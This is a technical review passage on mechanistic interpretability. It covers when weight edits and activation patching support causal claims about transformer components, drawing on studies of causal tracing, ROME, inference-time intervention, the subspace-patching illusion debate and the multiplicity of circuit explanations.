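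Testing a single setting such as α = 0 cannot show how a behaviour changes with α. If the behaviour scores 1 at α = 1 and 0 at α = 0, it may have declined steadily, hardly changed until α reached 0.1, or collapsed as soon as α fell below 0.9. Only a steady decline would give good control. Migliarini's three settings for L1H5 (1.1, 0 and −0.5) include none between 0 and 1. Measuring the attention score, the attention weight and the model's output at several settings would also show at which stage a linear response stops being linear.

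A weak effect is also ambiguous, because the component may contribute little or later components may be cancelling most of its contribution. To distinguish these cases, one can repeat the edit while holding later heads and MLPs at their unedited outputs. If the effect grows from 0.3 to 1, later components were offsetting 70% of it. The smaller number is relevant for steering, because the whole model will respond to the edit when people use it, but the larger number also matters for working out what the component contributes.

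Large or negative factors are risky because they may produce activations that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models never learned to respond sensibly to such states, so the resulting behaviour can be erratic and easy to misread. Which factors keep an activation within its normal range depends on the component. If the activation normally runs from −4 to 4, any α between −1 and 1 keeps it in that range. If it runs from 2 to 4, even α = 0 takes it outside, and α = −1 takes it much further. Checking the range on ordinary text before choosing the factors takes little work, but it is not a complete safeguard, since an activation can be normal by itself and still never occur with the rest of the residual stream.

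## When a successful edit supports a causal claim

An edit can control a behaviour smoothly and still reveal little about how the original model produces it. The statement that a component causes a behaviour can mean any of five things:

- Effect: editing the component changes the behaviour.
- Specificity: editing it changes the behaviour more than comparable edits do.
- Necessity: the behaviour disappears without the component.
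- Sufficiency: the component produces the behaviour when the other candidates are removed or neutralised.
- Use: the unedited model produces the behaviour through the component.

These claims can come apart even in a tiny network. Suppose a network should answer yes when an input signal s is 1 and no when s is 0, and that it answers yes whenever

y = 2s + 2α − 3

is positive. One component supplies the term 2s. Another supplies 2α, where α is its scale factor, and its input is the same on every prompt. In the trained network α is 1, so y is 1 when s = 1 and −1 when s = 0, and every answer is right. At α = 0, y is −1 or −3, and the network always answers no.

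Editing the second component therefore changes the behaviour, and the network cannot output "yes" without it. But this component only sets a threshold and carries no information about s. All the information that distinguishes one prompt from the other passes through the first component.

### What kind of cause a weight is

On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward helped to develop, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains what "the right way" excludes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but turning its needle by hand does not bring one, because air pressure causes both. Giving patients a drug may help them through their expectations even if the drug itself does nothing. An intervention I on X, used to test whether X causes Y, must therefore meet four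 conditions:

1. I alone determines the value of X.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Let X be the strength of a component, Y the behaviour and I the act of overwriting the stored weights. A researcher can meet all four conditions by changing only X and running the original and edited models on the same prompts. But the second condition fails if the edit changes something besides the component. For example, if a researcher edits the symmetric part by changing only the query weights, the skew-symmetric part changes too.

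*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a set of equations, one for each step, and an intervention as a replacement of one or more of them. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, and replacing a computation with a different formula is a soft one. A weight edit is soft because it replaces Wx with W′x for every input. The input and the intervention fully determine the network's output, so if the behaviour changes after a clean edit, the edit caused the change, and there is no hidden common cause to rule out.

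However, the causal claim is limited to the conditions under which the edit was tested. The encyclopedia defines a causal effect as the difference between the values Y would take under two settings of X, given a stated background. In nonlinear systems, that difference depends on the other causes, so an effect measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

The use claim requires more evidence. Pulling the handbrake slows a car, so the handbrake can be a cause of the car's speed, but drivers normally slow down with the foot brake. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts of a system, their interactions and the organisation that together produce a phenomenon. Intervening on one part shows what it can contribute, but finding out what it contributes in normal operation takes a different comparison.

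A weight cannot account for the difference between a model's answers to two prompts, because it is the same for both. What differs is the signal that passes through the component. Causal mediation analysis, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys, separates the effect that travels through a chosen part from the effect that takes other routes. For a singular component with input direction v, let a = v·x on one prompt and a′ on a contrasting prompt. If B is the measured behaviour, the component's share of the difference is

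(B with a replaced by a′ − B on the first prompt) / (B on the second prompt − B on the first prompt)

In the tiny network, the threshold component has a = a′, so its share is 0 even though removing it ruins the answers. The shares of several components don't have to add up to 1 in a nonlinear network.

### Where a fact is and where it can be changed

Two studies directly tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as which country Paris is in. They located each fact with causal tracing, which first adds random noise to the embedding of the subject to lower the probability of the correct answer. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the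 original MLP outputs at one token in a few adjacent layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns.

They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an earlier method that adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output matrix. They tried this in nine of the model's 28 layers and measured the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

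The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there succeeded. If editing worked best where a fact is stored, the two should be positively correlated, but the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

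The figure of 94.7% needs careful interpretation because edits succeeded almost completely in every layer except the last. Much of the variance therefore probably comes from that one layer, and there was little variation elsewhere for tracing to predict. But the high success rate is also evidence against inferring a fact's location from a successful edit, because if an edit works in nearly every layer, its success in one layer cannot show that the fact is stored there.

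Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information over many layers, and that a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they note that rearranging a transformer's layers usually ruins it, so the point at which information enters ought to matter. They conclude that causal tracing still measures where a model carries information, but that the best place to change the information is a separate question.

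### Optimal edits to random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where the evidence for localization at first looked strong. An earlier steering method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true from false answers, then adds a fixed vector to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes. Wang and Veitch applied it to 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B and tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored answers by multiplying a truthfulness rating by an informativeness rating, so a model could not score well by refusing to answer.

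The chosen heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), a comparison most researchers would accept as a matched random control. However, the random heads may have failed because of their vectors. The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the vectors, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor vector.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained rank-one updates to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, using 6,560 pairs. Updating the attention output matrices in every layer gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. Updating only the 16 chosen heads worked about as well, and so, often, did updating only the same random heads that had failed before.

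Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 randomly selected single heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as updating every layer, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. The probe-selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of prepared answers. Wang and Veitch conclude that the probe-selected heads may be special for such probabilities, but not for controlling the text the model writes.

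The single-head edits are less local than they sound. The change to the residual stream in a layer is

(a·o) Σₕ Wₕbₕ

where o holds the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, Wₕ is the output matrix of head h, and a and b are the trained vectors. Wang and Veitch restrict b to the chosen heads but leave a unrestricted. An edit to one head therefore writes through that head only, but its strength can depend on all 32. Some of the success of random heads may come from information that their neighbours carry. A version with a restricted to the same head would test this.

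Even so, the result shows that different claims need different comparisons. The original method worked better at the selected heads than at random ones, which supports the claim that those heads are especially suited to that kind of edit. It did not show that the model's truthfulness is located in them, because other heads gave the same control once suitable edits were found.

### Inserting a behaviour and disrupting one

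Both studies trained a model to do something new. A defender of localisation could reply that localisation might better predict where edits disrupt an existing behaviour. Disruption should require changing something the behaviour depends on, whereas inserting a false fact requires only a place where new content can enter.

Hase and colleagues tested this with four further kinds of edit. One erased the fact by making the true answer less probable, and another amplified it. A third made the model give the answer it had produced when noise was added to the subject. The fourth, fact forcing, made the model give the true answer despite the noise, which closely matches the conditions of causal tracing. They made the edits with ROME, with a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and by fine-tuning one or five layers.

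Across all these combinations, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 further percentage points of the variance in edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% on average, which left much of the variance unexplained, so the near-perfect success of the original edits cannot be the whole reason for the lack of a link between tracing and edit success. Tracing was most informative for fact forcing, but success at erasing a fact did not depend noticeably on where tracing had found it.

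This does not settle the matter for rescaling, because the erasing edits were trained changes to the weights and could suppress a fact by writing something stronger over it. Scaling a component to 0 can only remove its contribution. A learned scale factor is also much less able to introduce something new than a learned vector. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Stoehr and colleagues needed 912 numbers to scale the activation at every layer and token, but 1,459,200 to add a vector at each. When they repeated the training, the vectors converged to different directions each time, while the changes in their lengths were more consistent.

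If editing a component disrupts a behaviour, that doesn't show the component is specific to that behaviour, because the edit may have damaged something that many behaviours share. For example, deleting the strongest 1% of query and key directions in Llama lowered scores on maths, reading and science questions together, as one would expect from shared damage. An edit that fails to disrupt a behaviour doesn't rule the component out either, because other parts of the model can compensate for the damage (self-repair) and hide the component's contribution.

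Rescaling is also more than a disruption when the factor is far above 1 or below 0, because the edit then adds a large multiple of the component's output direction, much as a steering vector would. Amplifying the pronoun swap in GPT-2 twentyfold is an example.

### The subspace illusion

Mediation tests, which change activations instead of weights, can also mislead. Activation patching runs a model on one prompt while replacing some activations with those from another prompt. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activations along chosen directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace patching can change the output as intended by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

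They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The first hidden value, h₁, also varies with x but has no effect on y, and h₂ could affect y but is 0 for every input. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5. Patching h₃ gives the hidden vector (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This second patch takes the difference in h₁ between the two inputs and adds half of it to h₂, which changes the output.

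Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, information about which name came first affects where the name-mover heads attend. The researchers trained two directions to switch this information, one in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much patching along each direction reduced the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the average gap is zero, and a larger reduction means it has reversed.

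| What the patch replaces | Reduction in the gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

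Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching all of the MLP's activations, and removing the part of that direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of the effect. The output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. The effect of the residual-stream direction did not depend on an ignored part. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective MLP direction after replacing that MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is not evidence of what the MLP learned.

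Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions. They argue that the method found nothing where its patch flips 4% of predictions, whereas in the residual stream it flips about 70%. They also show that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit gap halves but the prediction stays the same. That example starts from a near tie, but in the actual experiment the gap averaged about 3.5, so losing nearly half of it is a substantial change, even if one component rarely flips the answer alone.

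Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that replaced one fact with another, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues are more convincing here, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it could simply learn to return the other answer. The name experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects and places.

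Their main technical objection concerns the copying network. They split the natural path h₃, or (0, 0, 1), into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test used on GPT-2 would reject the true path.

This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length moves the output all the way to 5. The illusory direction also passes the test, because the output depends on only one direction and both splits lead to it. The test therefore cannot distinguish true from illusory paths in this small network, whatever the vector's length. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix responds to 768 directions and a patch can fail.

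Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues still disagree about which description of a network is the real one. Both accept that rotating the hidden values of the copying network turns the illusory direction into the natural one. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which contains two copies of the input. Makelov and colleagues reply that heads and MLPs are natural units in a real transformer because they tend to do different jobs. They add that nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain an illusory direction, and that it is unlikely that all those MLPs take part. Their argument is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about which units are natural, and patching experiments cannot settle that.

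### From activations to weights

Part of the illusion also applies to weight edits. Makelov and colleagues proved that for any patch along one direction of an MLP's hidden activations, some rank-one change to the output matrix has the same effect at that token. Conversely, they approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with changes along single directions, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of each change that the original output matrix maps to zero, the edits almost completely stopped working. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed by making a matrix's output depend on parts of the activations that previously did not affect it. This may explain the results of Hase and colleagues, since such an edit could insert a fact into almost any MLP.

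Rescaling a singular component with a nonzero singular value cannot make a weight matrix respond to an input direction that it previously mapped to zero. The component's input direction v is perpendicular to all such directions, so the edit only changes how strongly the matrix responds along v.

Editing the eigenvalues of a query–key product's symmetric part is riskier, because its eigenvectors mix the directions that the head's queries and keys read. Rescaling L1H5's negative eigenvalues could therefore create responses that the trained head never had. Task vectors and steering directions can also introduce responses to new inputs, because fine-tuning is not limited to the directions that the original matrix read.

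Cancellation can mislead with any kind of component. Suppose two components of a matrix each write 3 units, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), and a later layer computes the first coordinate minus the second. Together they contribute nothing to the result, but removing either one changes it by 3, which makes that component look important. Patching the output of the whole matrix would reveal the cancellation, just as patching the whole MLP did in GPT-2. If patching the whole matrix makes no difference but removing one component makes a large difference, the intact model probably cancels that component's effect.

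### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may score perfectly on causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers asked which parts of the network were enough to compute the function and which logic gates those parts implemented.

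They found 85 circuits, or subsets of neurons and connections, that still gave every correct answer after the rest of the network was removed. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when they swapped values between inputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different placements in all.

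As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, 3,209 circuits worked.

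Some of these explanations may not be real rivals. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, but the two places may be successive stages of one path. Large language models also perform many tasks with the same weights, which might rule out some explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such models, but they argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears with scale should show why.

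The circuit result is the one that applies most directly to weight edits, because removing a connection is the same as setting its weight to 0. The singular components that a learned mask keeps may likewise be only one of many sufficient sets. Choosing the smallest set does not solve this, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and having one more neuron than another circuit does not seem to make a circuit wrong.

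Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Several explanations can meet that standard. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually runs needs further constraints, such as an account of why the parts left out of the explanation make no difference.

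### Tests for a weight edit

An edit cannot support a causal claim about one attention head if its effect follows from the algebra alone, because the same effect would have occurred in any head. The researcher should also measure the effect in the running model, since a change in the attention score may disappear in softmax or in later layers.

Showing that an effect is specific to the chosen edit requires comparing it with random edits that change both the weights and the activations by the same amount, and with edits to other heads, layers and matrices. These alternatives should be searched as thoroughly as the favoured site. If a researcher picks the best of 500 edits there, the fair comparison is the best of 500 edits somewhere else rather than a single random edit.

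Scaling in both directions helps rule out general damage as the explanation for an edit's effect. Almost any harmful edit can weaken a skill, but few will strengthen it when reversed. Stoehr and colleagues built both directions into their training objective, which rewards an intervention for favouring the right answer at a strength of +1 and the wrong answer at −1. It also penalises changes to the probabilities of unrelated words. The objective covers only the next word, so wider tests of side effects are still necessary.

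Mediation analysis tests the claim that the model uses the component. The researcher must swap the component's signal between contrasting prompts at its normal strength, let the change pass through the rest of the network, and check whether other parts of the matrix cancel it. If the proposed explanation includes a later step, such as a shift in attention, the researcher should also hold that step fixed and see whether the effect disappears.

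The table applies these tests to five edits. The column on learned masks includes the pronoun swap.

| Test | L1H5 eigenvalues | Query–key damping | Top singular values | Learned masks | Mamba decay rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not guaranteed by algebra | Only the survival of categories | Yes | Yes | Normal swap yes, strong amplification hardly | Yes, for long-text prediction |
| Matched random control | None | Number of components only | Rank and energy | No figures given | None |
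| Other sites | None edited | Other layers | Other matrices in the same layers | All heads and MLPs searched, no rival sets | Step size, with similar gains |
| Both directions | Yes, but only 10% upwards | Weakened and reversed | Weakened only | Swapped both ways | Constant factors only shorten memory |
| Running model | No | Yes | Yes | Masks yes, swap only at the output | Yes |
| Side effects | Judged by eye | Two general tests | Perplexity and other tasks | Not measured beyond the task | Short-text perplexity |
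| Mediation | No | Later attention measured, not held fixed | Attention measured, not held fixed | Direct effect of a group | State size measured, not held fixed |

Most of the gaps are tests that nobody has reported, rather than tests that an edit failed. How much each gap matters depends on what the edit is for. Someone who wants fewer invented objects in image descriptions needs the edit to work in the running model with tolerable side effects, and can ignore whether editing another layer would have worked as well. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads requires much stronger evidence. Wang and Veitch note that the monitored location must be at least necessary for the behaviour, because otherwise the behaviour can change while the monitored heads stay the same.
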